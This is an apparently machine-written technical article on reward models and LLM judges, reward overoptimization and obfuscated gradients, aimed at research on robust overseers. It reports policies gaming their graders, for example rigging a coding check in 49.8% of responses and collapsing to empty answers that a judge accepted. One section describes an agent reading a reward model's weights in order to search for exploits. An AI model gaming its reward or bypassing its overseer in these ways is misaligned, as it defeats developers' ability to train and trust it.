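# Reward models and judges that stay accurate when a policy is optimized against them

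## Reward models, judges and the policies trained against them

After a language model learns to predict text, developers train it further to give useful answers. For some tasks, a program can check the result, for example by running unit tests on code. Nobody can write such a program for a summary or a piece of advice, and people are too slow and expensive to grade every response used in training. Developers therefore use a second model, the *overseer*, to score the responses of the model being trained, the *policy*. The score is called a *proxy reward* because it stands in for a quality that nobody can measure directly at that scale. This method comes from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the technique behind the first release of ChatGPT.

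There are two main kinds of overseer. A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns one number. A language-model judge is an ordinary language model that receives grading instructions with the responses and writes a verdict.

### How a reward model learns from comparisons

People find it easier to choose between two answers than to put a number on one, so the training data usually consist of prompts with two responses each, one of them marked as better. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the usual construction. The developer takes a language model and adds a small linear layer, which turns the model's internal state at the last token into a score $r(x, y)$ for response $y$ to prompt $x$. The Bradley-Terry model then links scores to choices. It sets the probability that a person prefers the chosen response $y_c$ to the rejected one $y_r$ at

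$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The formula has a history in economics and psychology. As Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026) explain in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, it follows from assuming that a person perceives each option's value plus some random noise and picks whichever looks better at that moment, with the noise drawn from a Gumbel distribution. Training minimizes the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the choice people actually made:

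$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big).$$

Suppose the reward model gives the chosen response 1.5 and the rejected one 0.5. The difference is 1, so the predicted probability is $\sigma(1) \approx 0.73$ and the loss is about 0.31. If the scores were reversed, the probability would be 0.27, the loss would be 1.31, and the correction to the weights would be larger. Adding 100 to both scores would change nothing, because the loss depends only on the gap between them. A score of 1.5 is therefore meaningful only in comparison with other scores for the same prompt.

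Comparisons are also consistent with many different reward functions, even with unlimited data, as Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) point out in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. A reward model can learn to reward incidental features that happen to correlate with quality. The labels are unreliable too. In the figures Casper and colleagues collected, agreement between annotators, or between annotators and researchers, ranges from 63% to 77%.

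### How a judge reaches a verdict

A judge needs only a prompt, with no comparison data. Lambert reproduces an influential prompt from MT-Bench, a test of chat ability. It instructs the model to act as an impartial judge, gives it the user's question and two answers, and lists factors to weigh, such as accuracy and depth. It also warns against favoring an answer for its position, its length or the name of the assistant. The model must first give a short explanation, then one of three fixed codes for the first answer, the second or a tie, which a program can convert into a reward. More recent setups also give the judge a rubric written for the specific request. For a request to suggest five obscure museum artifacts, one rubric has hard rules (exactly five, each from a different culture and period) and looser principles about clarity and engaging language.

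Lambert estimates that a comparison costs a dollar or more from a human and less than a cent from a model. As a rule of thumb, he says, human labels are noisier but less biased than model labels. The bias matters when a policy is trained on a judge's labels because it pushes every update in the same direction, while random errors tend to cancel over many updates.

Reward models and judges are often used together. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI method, a language model compares responses against written principles, and its verdicts become the training data for a reward model. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) counts human labels, AI labels and automatic checkers as proxies because each leaves out part of what people want.

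### What the policy maximizes

The standard training objective rewards the policy for high scores and charges it for moving away from its starting point:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big).$$

The first term is the average score of the responses $y$ that the policy $\pi$ generates to training prompts $x$. The second term, the *KL penalty*, is the coefficient $\beta$ times the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy's output distribution has drifted from that of $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, a frozen copy of the model from before this stage of training. To estimate the divergence, a developer samples responses from the policy and averages $\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)$. A response that has become twice as likely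 contributes $\log 2 \approx 0.69$, so at $\beta = 0.1$ its penalty is 0.07 points of reward. Casper and colleagues note that without the KL penalty, language models in reinforcement learning often end up producing nonsense that scores well.

The objective has an exact solution, which Zeng and colleagues give:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

The exponential amplifies small errors. Suppose the starting model produces a flawed style of answer once in a thousand responses, and an overseer scores that style one point above all other answers, which score about the same. At $\beta = 0.1$, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of the flawed style by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, and produces it roughly 96% of the time. At $\beta = 1$, the odds rise by a factor of 2.7, which hardly anyone would notice. Real training stops short of the optimum but shifts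 the policy in the same direction. *CriticHack* (2026), a study of visual reward models for robots, uses this formula to predict which outcomes optimization will amplify.

Training approaches that solution in small steps, and the *advantage* decides which way each step goes. In one common scheme the policy writes several responses to the same prompt, the overseer scores them, and a response's advantage $A$ is its score minus the group's average. The update to the policy's weights $\theta$ is then proportional to

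$$A \cdot \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x).$$

The gradient points in the direction that makes $y$ more likely. A positive advantage moves the weights in that direction, and a negative one moves them in the opposite direction.

If four responses score 2.0, 1.0, 0.5 and 0.5, the average is 1.0 and the advantages are +1.0, 0, −0.5 and −0.5, so training reinforces only the first response. If the overseer overrates the third by 1.5 points, the average rises to 1.375 and the advantages become +0.625, −0.375, +0.625 and −0.875. Training now reinforces the bad third response as strongly as the first, and begins to suppress the second, which the overseer scored correctly. An error that raised all four scores equally would have no effect. Some algorithms also divide by the group's standard deviation, which changes the size of the advantages but not their signs.

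### Reward hacking and the gold-reward experiment

*Reward hacking* occurs when proxy reward rises while true quality stalls or falls. Detecting it requires a *gold reward*, a trusted judgment of quality (from people, a stronger model or a known answer) that is not used to score the policy during training.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gave the field its standard picture of overoptimization. The researchers wanted to measure how far a policy can be optimized against a reward model before quality drops, but collecting enough human labels would have cost too much. They instead used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, called the gold model, to label 100,000 pairs of responses, and held back a tenth of the pairs for testing. They trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on the gold model's labels. They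 then optimized against the proxies, either by reinforcement learning or by best-of-$n$ sampling, in which the policy generates $n$ responses and the proxy picks one, and scored the results with the gold model.

Proxy scores kept climbing. Gold scores climbed with them for a while, then turned down. With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and $a$ and $b$ for constants fitted separately to each method, the gold scores followed

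$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(a - b \log d).$$

The first curve peaks at $d = a/2b$, so a smaller $b$ means a policy can move further before quality starts to fall. In these experiments, $b$ shrank smoothly as the proxy grew. The researchers chose the best-of-$n$ formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it held at $n = 60{,}000$. They attribute the downturn mainly to the policy leaving the region that the proxy's training data covered. For example, if longer answers were always better in the data, the proxy learns to reward length and continues to do so well past the point where length helps.

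In this set-up, the KL penalty slowed the policy's movement but did not improve the gold reward at a given distance from the starting point, so it worked like stopping early. Gao and colleagues caution that this finding may be sensitive to training settings. A larger caveat is that their gold standard was itself a learned model, so the experiment does not capture any gap between what labelers choose and what people want.

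The same pattern appears in models newer than those of 2022. *Better Call Reward* (2026) reports on a legal reasoning model whose smoothed proxy reward rose during training while its accuracy on 320 held-out examples fell by 0.43. The model got 141 examples wrong that it had previously answered correctly, and got 4 right that it had previously missed. Its responses grew 86 words longer, with more citations and more legalese. Accuracy dropped early in training, falling from 0.50 to 0.33 on a smaller held-out set between steps 15 and 45 of a 476-step run, while the logged KL divergence was still under 0.01. A low KL divergence is therefore weak reassurance, as Gao and colleagues had noted, because a small, well-targeted change to a policy can greatly alter its behavior.

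### Adversarial examples and projected gradient descent

An *adversarial example* is an input built, or found by search, to make a model misjudge it. In the classic cases, changing every pixel of an image by an amount too small to see makes a classifier that had recognized the image give it a confident wrong label. For an overseer, the equivalent is a poor response with a high score. Gao and colleagues call adversarial robustness a closely related field, although a policy in training has no attacker behind it. The policy generates responses, and the updates favor the ones that score well, whether or not they deserve their scores.

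*Projected gradient descent* is the standard way to search for adversarial examples when the model's weights are available (white-box access, as opposed to seeing only the scores). The search begins at the original input or at a random point near it. It computes the gradient of the model's error with respect to the input, takes a small step in the direction that increases the error, and, if the step has gone further from the original than an allowed distance $\varepsilon$, moves the input back to the nearest permitted point. Then it repeats. In symbols,

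$$x_{t+1} = \Pi_{\varepsilon}\big(x_t + \eta\, \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x \mathcal{L}(x_t))\big),$$

where $\eta$ is the step size and $\Pi_\varepsilon$ the projection back into the permitted region. Images suit the method because pixel values vary almost continuously. Text comes in discrete tokens, so for language models the search usually runs on the numerical vectors that represent tokens, and a point it finds there need not correspond to any text that a policy could write. The limit $\varepsilon$ does for this search roughly what the KL penalty does for a policy, in that both restrict how far the optimizer may go to find a mistake.

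### Validity and benchmark accuracy

Most papers that compare reward models report accuracy on a fixed benchmark, which is the share of prepared comparisons in which the better response gets the higher score. For an overseer that will train a policy, *validity* is a more useful property. An overseer is valid for a given policy if its ranking of the trained policy's outputs still agrees with gold reward. To test this, one samples several responses per prompt from the trained policy, ranks them by gold reward and counts how often the overseer agrees. Validity can change during training because the policy's outputs change.

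An overseer can have high accuracy but low validity, as the flawed style from the earlier example shows. On a benchmark of pairs sampled from the starting model, that style would appear in about one pair in 500. An overseer could misjudge all of those pairs and still score 99.8%, yet a policy trained against it would produce the flawed style almost every time. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical treatment that shares its title with Lambert's book, makes the general point that good predictions on the distribution that supplied the training data do not guarantee good predictions on the shifted distribution that an optimized policy creates.

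Measurements support this, though benchmarks are still useful. *RewardBench 2* (2025), which introduced one of the main benchmarks, found that high scores strongly predicted performance in best-of-$n$ sampling but were necessary, not sufficient, for good results in reinforcement learning. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) compared reward models by the quality of the policies they trained. Accuracy on the training prompts predicted that quality much better than accuracy on RewardBench 2, which was negatively correlated with it. Measures that accounted for whether an error does harm also predicted quality better than plain accuracy. This is consistent with how advantages are calculated, since some errors cancel out and others flip an advantage's sign.

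Validity is harder to measure than accuracy. Casper and colleagues observe that developers mostly use reward models where no true reward is available, so the usual check is to train a policy and have people look at what it writes. This check is slow and noisy, and it relies on human approval, the same signal that trained the reward model. An error that fools people is therefore likely to be missed in both the training data and the check.

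### Why resistance is a matter of degree

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) proved in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* that an overseer no policy could exploit is close to impossible. They call a pair of reward functions *hackable* if moving from one policy to another can raise expected reward under the first function while lowering it under the second. Over the set of all stochastic policies, a pair can be unhackable only if one function is constant or if both rank all policies in the same order, in which case the proxy is not a simplification of the true reward.

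A proxy that ranks every response correctly can still favor a worse policy, because a policy can mix responses. Suppose gold reward gives responses A, B and C the values 3, 2 and 0, and the proxy ranks them in the same order but gives them 3, 1 and 0. A policy that always answers B earns 2 in gold reward and 1 by the proxy, while one that answers A half the time and C the other half earns 1.5 by both. Switching from the first policy to the second raises the proxy score and lowers true quality. Validity requires only a correct ranking of single outputs, so it doesn't guarantee that a policy with a higher proxy score is better, even among policies that score close to the maximum on the proxy.

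Skalse and colleagues say the theorem is arguably too strict. It covers finite environments and counts any bad path between policies, however unlikely training is to take it. In the example above, an optimizer would probably continue past the mixture to answering A every time, which is best by both measures. If the set of available policies is finite, useful unhackable proxies always exist. Whether a hackable overseer is hacked in practice depends on how many of its errors the policy can reach and how hard training pushes toward them. Skalse and colleagues therefore conclude that anyone who optimizes a proxy has to limit either the policies available or the optimization itself.

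## How training pressure reaches an overseer, with and without its gradients

An overseer's mistakes affect a policy through the updates training makes to the policy's weights. An optimizer can compute those updates by differentiating through the overseer, which shows how to change each part of an output to raise its score. It can also sample outputs, score them with the overseer and make the high-scoring ones more likely. Developers train image generators both ways, but they nearly always train language models using only the scores.

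### Reward backpropagation in image generators

A diffusion model makes an image by starting from random noise and removing a little of it at a time, often over about 50 steps. The finished image $x_0$ is a differentiable function of the model's weights $\theta$, and most image reward models are differentiable functions of the image. The chain rule connects the two:

$$\nabla_\theta\, r(x_0) = \frac{\partial r}{\partial x_0}\cdot\frac{\partial x_0}{\partial \theta}.$$

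The first factor in the reward gradient is the change in score per unit change in each pixel, which projected gradient descent also uses to build adversarial examples. The second converts those pixel changes into changes to the generator's weights. Reward backpropagation therefore resembles an adversarial attack that changes the generator instead of a single image. Engineers run into the same problem when they optimize a design by gradient ascent on a learned model of its performance.

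The main practical difficulty is the length of the chain. Clark, Vicol and colleagues (2023), in *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards*, sent the gradient back through all 50 steps and found that it could explode. Their method, DRaFT, worked better when they differentiated through only the last few steps, and the best trade-off between reward and computation came from using just the last one. Related methods differ mainly in where they cut the chain:

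- ReFL, an earlier method, stops at a random step near the end, predicts the finished image in one jump and scores the prediction.
- AlignProp, the method of *Aligning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Reward Backpropagation* (2023), cuts the chain at a random point.
- DRTune blocks the gradient at the input to the denoising network, which avoids long products of derivatives and lets the early steps learn too.

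DRaFT raised scores from a model that rates images for beauty more than 200 times faster than reinforcement learning did. The images improved at first, then became nearly identical, all with high scores. Clark and colleagues also used the same training algorithm with a different reward, an image classifier's confidence in a wrong label. They trained the generator to draw mice that the classifier would label as cats, and the animals kept their mouse shapes but took on catlike textures.

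### Reward gradients for text

Gradients can't pass through text because its tokens are discrete. A reward model's score is differentiable with respect to the embeddings, the vectors that represent the tokens, but not with respect to the choice of token.

Tejaswi, Rout and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Aware Reward Guidance for Diffusion Language Model Alignment*, worked on this problem in diffusion language models, which start from a fully masked text and fill in several positions at a time. At each masked position the model has a probability $q_k$ for every token $k$ in its vocabulary. One existing solution feeds the reward model the average embedding,

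$$e_{\text{soft}} = \sum_k q_k E_k,$$

where $E_k$ is the embedding of token $k$. This gives clean gradients, but if many tokens are plausible, the average lies far from any real token and the reward model has never met such an input in training. Another solution scores a sampled token, with embedding $e_{\text{hard}}$, and passes the gradient back as if the input had been the average. The score is then reliable, but the gradient belongs to a different point from the one it updates.

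Tejaswi and colleagues' method, EntRGi, mixes the two according to the model's uncertainty:

$$e = (1-w)\,e_{\text{soft}} + w\,e_{\text{hard}}, \qquad w = \frac{H(q)}{\log K},$$

where $H(q)$ is the entropy of the distribution and $K$ the size of the vocabulary. If the model is almost certain of a token, $w$ is near 0 and the average is already close to a real embedding. If all tokens are about equally likely, $w$ is near 1 and the reward model receives the sampled one. At every denoising step the method takes a few gradient steps on the token probabilities, fills in some positions and moves on.

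On prompts from RewardBench 2, at a sampling temperature of 0.7, the average reward of the best response was 3.91 with EntRGi and 2.99 with best-of-4 sampling, which uses no gradients. The score from a separate, much larger judge was 4.25 with EntRGi and 4.15 with best-of-4. Reward gradients can therefore improve text by a measure that isn't being optimized. But the judge's score collapsed with more than four gradient steps per denoising step, even though the reward on the RewardBench 2 prompts roughly kept improving up to five.

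Policies trained on the guided responses earned up to 70% more proxy reward than those trained with a score-only method for the same number of steps, but training was faster in clock time in only one of four settings. Because the gain is in proxy reward, it measures how quickly pressure builds and is only weak evidence of quality. Gradient methods also beat best-of-4 sampling when the policy and the reward model shared only about half of their vocabulary and the other tokens supplied no gradient.

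### Learning from scores alone

Score-only training needs no derivative of the overseer. The expected reward is $J = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y)\,r(y)$, and since $\nabla \pi = \pi\,\nabla \log \pi$, its gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[(r(y) - b)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y)\big].$$

The only derivative on the right is of the policy's log-probability. The overseer contributes a number, $r(y)$. If the baseline $b$ is the average score for the prompt, the term in parentheses is the advantage. Subtracting the baseline reduces the noise in the gradient without changing its expected value.

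GRPO, a popular language-model algorithm, needs several different outputs to compare. Some image generators have no randomness after the initial noise, so Flow-GRPO, which brought the algorithm to image generation, adds noise during the denoising steps. *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (Liu, He and Li, 2026) describes how Flow-GRPO then trains on group advantages, as GRPO does for text, and clips the update so that no single batch changes the policy too much. The paper also covers Euphonium, a hybrid that uses reward gradients to steer the sampling and reportedly converged 1.66 times faster on video generation.

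This route uses only the overseer's score, so it works even when the overseer has no useful gradient. *ReDiF* (Tighkhorshid, Dehghanian and Rabiee, 2025) added a reward for images that compress to small JPEG files. File size is a whole number of bytes, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere and backpropagating the reward would provide no training signal. The paper's score-only optimizer still pushed the sample images shown toward large areas of flat, dark color, which compress well. Clark and colleagues had also optimized for compressibility, but they used a differentiable imitation of JPEG instead of the real program.

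### The two routes in a linear example

Tighkhorshid and colleagues note that both methods estimate the same gradient on average when they sample outputs by the same random process. The estimates differ in how noisy they are, and the effect of this difference is easy to calculate when the overseer is linear.

Suppose a vector $h$ of 1,000 features describes an output. The true reward is $v \cdot h$ and the overseer's is $w \cdot h$, with $w = v + e$. Let $v$ have length 1, and let the error $e$ have length 2 and lie at right angles to $v$. The length of $w$ is then $\sqrt{1^2 + 2^2} = \sqrt5 \approx 2.24$. An optimizer with white-box access moves straight along $w$, and a step of length $d$ changes the two rewards by

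$$\Delta_{\text{proxy}} = \sqrt5\,d \approx 2.24\,d, \qquad \Delta_{\text{true}} = \frac{d}{\sqrt5} \approx 0.45\,d.$$

Four fifths of the proxy's rise comes from the error. A step of the same length along $v$ would have raised both rewards by $d$.

Now suppose the optimizer cannot read $w$. It tries $N$ random displacements $z_i$, drawn from a standard normal distribution, and records how much each one changes the score. It then averages the displacements, weighted by those changes:

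$$\hat g = \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N (w\cdot z_i)\,z_i.$$

The average of this estimate over many repetitions is exactly $w$. In any one estimate there is also noise, spread over the other 999 dimensions, so the expected cosine between $\hat g$ and $w$ is about

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + 999/N}},$$

which is 0.30 for 100 samples and 0.95 for 10,000. With 100 samples, a step of length $d$ raises the proxy by about $0.67d$ and the true reward by $0.13d$. Both gains are smaller than before, but the ratio between them is still five to one. Noise slows the optimizer down without steering it away from the overseer's error. A training run also accumulates samples: a hundred updates with 100 samples each use 10,000 in total, and much of the noise cancels along the way.

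In this example the true reward never falls, because nothing penalizes movement along $e$. If quality drops by $\tfrac{c}{2}u^2$ after a movement of length $u$ along $e$, the true reward at distance $d$ along $w$ becomes $0.45d - 0.4c\,d^2$. It peaks at $d \approx 0.56/c$, while the proxy keeps rising. Gao and colleagues found a true-reward curve of the same shape for best-of-$n$ sampling.

Real overseers are curved, which creates a difference the example leaves out. A gradient can point toward outputs the policy has never produced, whereas a score-only update reinforces only what the policy samples. With scores alone, an exploit may therefore go unused for a long time and then spread quickly. In a coding experiment in *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), a language model trained on scores from a flawed grader exploited the grader reliably once it had found out how. Under the prompt prefix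 matched to training, 49.8% of responses rigged the check while giving a wrong solution. A stronger KL penalty suppressed the cheating but also removed most of the benefit of training, keeping accuracy within three points of the untrained model.

### Score-only hacking in image generation

In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) relay a hypothesis from earlier work that ReFL and DRaFT are more prone to reward hacking because they use the reward's gradients directly. Their own experiments instead examine how severe reward hacking is when training uses only the reward's scores. They trained an image generator, Janus-Pro, against a model of human preferences, an object detector, a model that checks whether the image matches the prompt, and a combination of the first two.

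Reward hacking occurred in all four set-ups. Training against the preference model led to oversaturated colors, and training against either of the other two single rewards led to simple scenes centered on the requested objects. All four also produced structural defects such as duplicated limbs and warped tennis rackets. In the run against the preference model, the evaluation metrics began to collapse shortly after 1,200 steps.

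To find out why, the researchers collected 202 pairs of images in which one had visible defects and the other did not. The preference model scored the clean image higher in 53% of pairs, barely better than chance, and a widely used aesthetic score did so in 42%. The object detector gave both images the same score in 143 pairs. Because these rewards did not detect the defects, optimizing for them did not discourage defects, whether or not training used their gradients.

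The researchers then built an extra reward by refining a vision-language model's instructions on about 200 example images. This reward ranked 80% of the pairs correctly. Adding it to the preference model raised realism on WISE, an image-generation benchmark, from 0.45 to 0.58, but lowered the aesthetic score from 0.61 to 0.55. Even without the extra reward, every trained generator scored higher on realism than the untrained generator, which scored 0.36. Hacking in these runs introduced specific new defects and reduced the gains, but it did not make the images worse overall on this benchmark.

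### Whether gradient access makes hacking faster or worse

*Efficient Diversity-Preserving Diffusion Alignment via Gradient-Informed GFlowNets* (2024) trained Stable Diffusion for 200 updates with each of several methods, including DDPO, a score-only method. It measured drift with the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of two sets of images and is lower when they are more alike. Even the untrained model scores above zero, because separate batches of its images differ by chance.

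| Method | Aesthetic score | Diversity | Drift from untrained model | Drift when trained on ImageReward instead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 5.83 | 35.9 | 216 | 468 |
| DDPO (scores only) | 6.68 | 33.0 | 312 | 714 |
| ReFL (gradients) | 9.53 | 8.2 | 1,765 | 597 |
| DRaFT, last step only (gradients) | 10.16 | 4.2 | 1,665 | 531 |

On the aesthetic score, the gradient methods did far more damage, but they also pushed the reward much higher. DDPO might do as much damage if it reached the same reward. With ImageReward, a model of human preferences, DDPO instead drifted furthest and gained the least reward. The linear example predicts this pattern when estimates are noisy, because much of the movement is then in directions that don't raise the score.

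A fairer test would compare the methods at similar rewards. *Diffusion Alignment as Variational Expectation-Maximization* (2025) comes close because it evaluated DDPO and DRaFT at their last checkpoints before over-optimization. DRaFT had the higher aesthetic score, 7.22 against 6.83, and diversity was nearly equal. ImageReward, used as an independent check, had fallen from 0.90 to 0.19 for DRaFT and 0.27 for DDPO. That 0.08 difference is much smaller than the variation between the three runs of each method. DDPO had a training budget of 500 epochs, and DRaFT had 100.

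Tighkhorshid and colleagues matched computation instead. They trained image generators to reproduce in a few steps what a teacher model makes in many, either using only the reward's score or backpropagating through the reward. Both routes had the same reward, starting point and budget. Score-only training gave better (lower) FID in all four comparisons. On one dataset it reached 27.4, against 31.8 for backpropagation and 31.5 for the untrained student. Backpropagation therefore didn't improve FID on that dataset, which could reflect hacking or poor optimization. The gradient runs also used deterministic sampling and a shortened chain, so gradient access wasn't the only difference. When score-only training continued past its budget, its images developed artifacts too.

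The choice among score-only methods also matters. In *Explore or Converge?*, Yan, Peng and colleagues (2026) used seven of them to train models to an aesthetic score of about 6.0 and found FIDs from 49 to 101. The Flow-GRPO paper also reported less hacking, but without formally analyzing the cause, as *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models* (2026) notes.

The disagreement is partly about what counts as hacking. Clark and colleagues treat a collapse in diversity as a sign of a deficient reward. *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) argues that it follows from maximizing expected reward, since the best strategy is to produce only the highest-scoring images. This applies with or without the overseer's gradients, even if the reward is perfect. Lost diversity is therefore weak evidence that an optimizer has exploited an overseer's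 errors.

No published comparison appears to hold KL divergence equal, which is needed to separate the effect of gradients from the effect of the policy moving further from its starting point. It is well established that gradients raise proxy reward faster, but whether they do more harm for the same gain is still an open question.

### An optimizer with gradients and an agent with weights

"White-box access" to an overseer can mean that the training software can read the overseer's weights or that the policy can. In reward backpropagation, the training software uses those weights to compute the gradient that updates the policy, but the policy receives neither the weights nor the gradient as input. It may learn to produce outputs that fool the overseer without representing anything about how the overseer works.

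A policy that acts as an agent could get the reward model's weights itself, for instance if it can run code on a machine where they are stored. It could then search for high-scoring outputs while working on a task and submit the best one, even if the training algorithm used only scores. This would remove the main limit on reward hacking in score-only training, which is that the policy has to find an exploit by chance before training can reinforce it.

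An optimizer that uses the overseer's gradients and an agent that can run the overseer call for different precautions. Making the overseer non-differentiable, or training only on scores, keeps gradients from the optimizer but does not stop an agent from running the overseer and searching by trial and error. Restricting file access keeps the weights from the agent but doesn't affect an optimizer that already has them.

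## Obfuscated gradients and tests that overstate robustness

Removing an overseer's gradients can make it look safer without correcting any of its errors. Researchers who defend image classifiers met this problem first. Many of their defenses held up against projected gradient descent only because the search could no longer tell which way to go. The images that fooled the classifier still existed. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, called the effect *obfuscated gradients* and described three kinds:

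- Shattered gradients are missing or wrong, usually because the model includes a step with no useful derivative, such as rounding. Numerical instability can have the same effect.
- Stochastic gradients come from randomness in the model or in how it processes its input. Each query then measures a slightly different function, and a single gradient can point the wrong way.
- Vanishing or exploding gradients arise when a defense runs a network many times in a row. The gradient can then shrink to nothing or blow up, as it can in a 50-step image generator.

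Athalye and colleagues examined nine defenses from ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. All nine had been presented as robust to white-box attacks, though without a formal proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients. New attacks defeated six of those completely and one partly, while changing the images no more than the original tests had allowed. The other two defenses used adversarial training, which trains a model on adversarial examples, and their claimed robustness held.

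One of the broken defenses replaced each pixel value with a row of zeros and ones. Its designers had measured 50% accuracy under attack, and the new attack reduced that to 0%. When combined with adversarial training, the defense had seemed to reach 80%, but the new attack reduced that to 30%, which is worse than adversarial training achieves alone. This happened because the model had trained against a weak attack and learned to resist only that attack.

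### Why a substitute or an average restores the attack

An attacker can work with an approximate gradient. An operation such as rounding or image compression has no useful derivative, but its output is close to its input. So the attacker can run the real model forward and, when computing the gradient, treat the operation as if it changed nothing, or replace it with a smooth function that resembles it. Each gradient is slightly wrong, but the search still makes progress over many iterations if the substitute is similar enough to the original.

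Randomness calls for averaging. If $t$ is a random change to the input $x$ and $f$ is the model, then

$$\nabla_x\, \mathbb{E}_t\big[f(t(x))\big] = \mathbb{E}_t\big[\nabla_x f(t(x))\big],$$

so the average of several sampled gradients estimates the gradient of the model's average output. Ten samples per step were enough against one defense. The designers of another, which randomly resized and padded each image, had dismissed an attack over many random choices as "computationally impossible". Averaging cut its accuracy from 32.8% to zero. For the third kind of obfuscation, the attacker can often rewrite the search so that the long chain of derivatives drops out.

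Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) reached a similar conclusion in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, partly with attacks that use no gradients. These attacks search using the scores of randomly altered images, much like the score-only optimizer in the linear example. They also point out that a classifier becomes non-differentiable if it outputs only its top choice, which removes the gradient without correcting any errors.

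### Verdicts and thresholds in score-only training

A language-model judge that answers only "pass" or "fail" is like that classifier. Its verdict stays the same under most small changes to a response, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. The same is true of a reward model whose score a developer converts to 0 or 1 at a threshold. Neither hinders score-only training, which doesn't use that gradient.

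A threshold can magnify an error. Suppose an overseer scores four responses 0.9, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.2, and the second is a bad response that it overrates. The advantages are +0.3, +0.1, 0 and −0.4. If scores above 0.65 become 1 and the rest become 0, the advantages change to +0.5, +0.5, −0.5 and −0.5. Training now reinforces the bad response five times as strongly as before, and as strongly as the best response. A threshold does limit the reward from an exploit, since a response with an absurdly high score gets no more reward than a good one.

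Policies do hack binary judges in practice. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of errors in verifiers, the programs and models that mark responses as right or wrong during training. In one study, 5 of 10 training runs against a binary judge collapsed on a mathematics dataset. Most of those 5 settled on empty responses, which the judge accepted, within about 170 steps. In another study, 94% of a policy's outputs turned into the same stock opening phrase.

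### When noise slows training and when it redirects it

A developer might instead add random noise to the overseer's scores. If the noise averages zero and doesn't depend on the response, the expected update stays the same, and the noise at most makes training less efficient. *ReDit* (2025) describes a method that adds such noise to discrete rewards, and reports faster and more stable training.

With pass-or-fail verdicts, noise means that some verdicts flip. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what this does to GRPO. Let TPR be the share of good responses that pass and FPR the share of bad responses that pass. If the chance of an error depends only on whether the response is good or bad, the average verdicts for the two groups differ by

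$$J = \mathrm{TPR} - \mathrm{FPR}.$$

GRPO divides by the standard deviation $\sigma$ of the verdicts, so the average advantages of good and bad responses differ by $J/\sigma$, where $J$ is the judge's pass rate on good responses minus its pass rate on bad ones. A judge that passes 80% of good responses and 30% of bad ones has $J = 0.5$. When half of the responses are good, the difference in average advantage is about 1.0, compared with 2.0 for a perfect judge, and the policy improves about half as fast. In this model, bad responses eventually disappear whenever $J$ is positive. The policy drifts when $J = 0$, and bad responses come to dominate when $J$ is negative. Rad and colleagues saw the same reversal when they flipped test results while training a 3-billion-parameter model to write Python.

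Real runs follow the formula less neatly. Gupta and Joshi cite a run in which Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on a mathematics test with the rewards for 40% of questions flipped, against 75.9% with none flipped. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with 30% flipped, where $J$ was still 0.4. The type of error also matters. In coding experiments at $J = 0.3$, final scores were 14.6 when most errors were false passes and 16.0 when most were false failures, compared with 20.8 for clean verdicts. The formula suggests that false passes do more harm because, while most responses are still wrong, frequent false passes make the verdicts more varied, which raises $\sigma$ and shrinks the advantages.

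Noise changes the outcome of training if its average effect differs between responses. Suppose a judge passes a response when its internal score plus a random error exceeds 0.5. A clear response has an internal score of 0.4, and the error has a standard deviation of 0.1. A confusing response has an internal score of 0.3, but the error has a standard deviation of 0.5. Both responses would always fail without the noise, but with it the clear response passes 16% of the time and the confusing one 34%, so training favors the confusing response.

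Randomly changing the response itself before scoring it can make a judge harder to exploit. If the judge scores a random paraphrase, an exploit that depends on exact wording loses most of its average score, while a good answer should keep nearly all of its own. Randomized smoothing, a way of proving robustness, also relies on averaging over random changes. The benefit comes from the change in the average score, so it would be just as large if the judge averaged its scores over many paraphrases and reported the result without noise. Neither method lowers the score of an exploit that survives paraphrasing.

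Errors that depend on a feature of the response don't average out. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) added errors to a perfect arithmetic checker and trained two small models against it. Randomly flipping verdicts or wrongly rejecting a common answer format delayed learning, but the models ended up about as accurate as with the perfect checker. When the checker accepted answers that were close but wrong, it was passing nearly all wrong answers by about step 50, and progress stalled.

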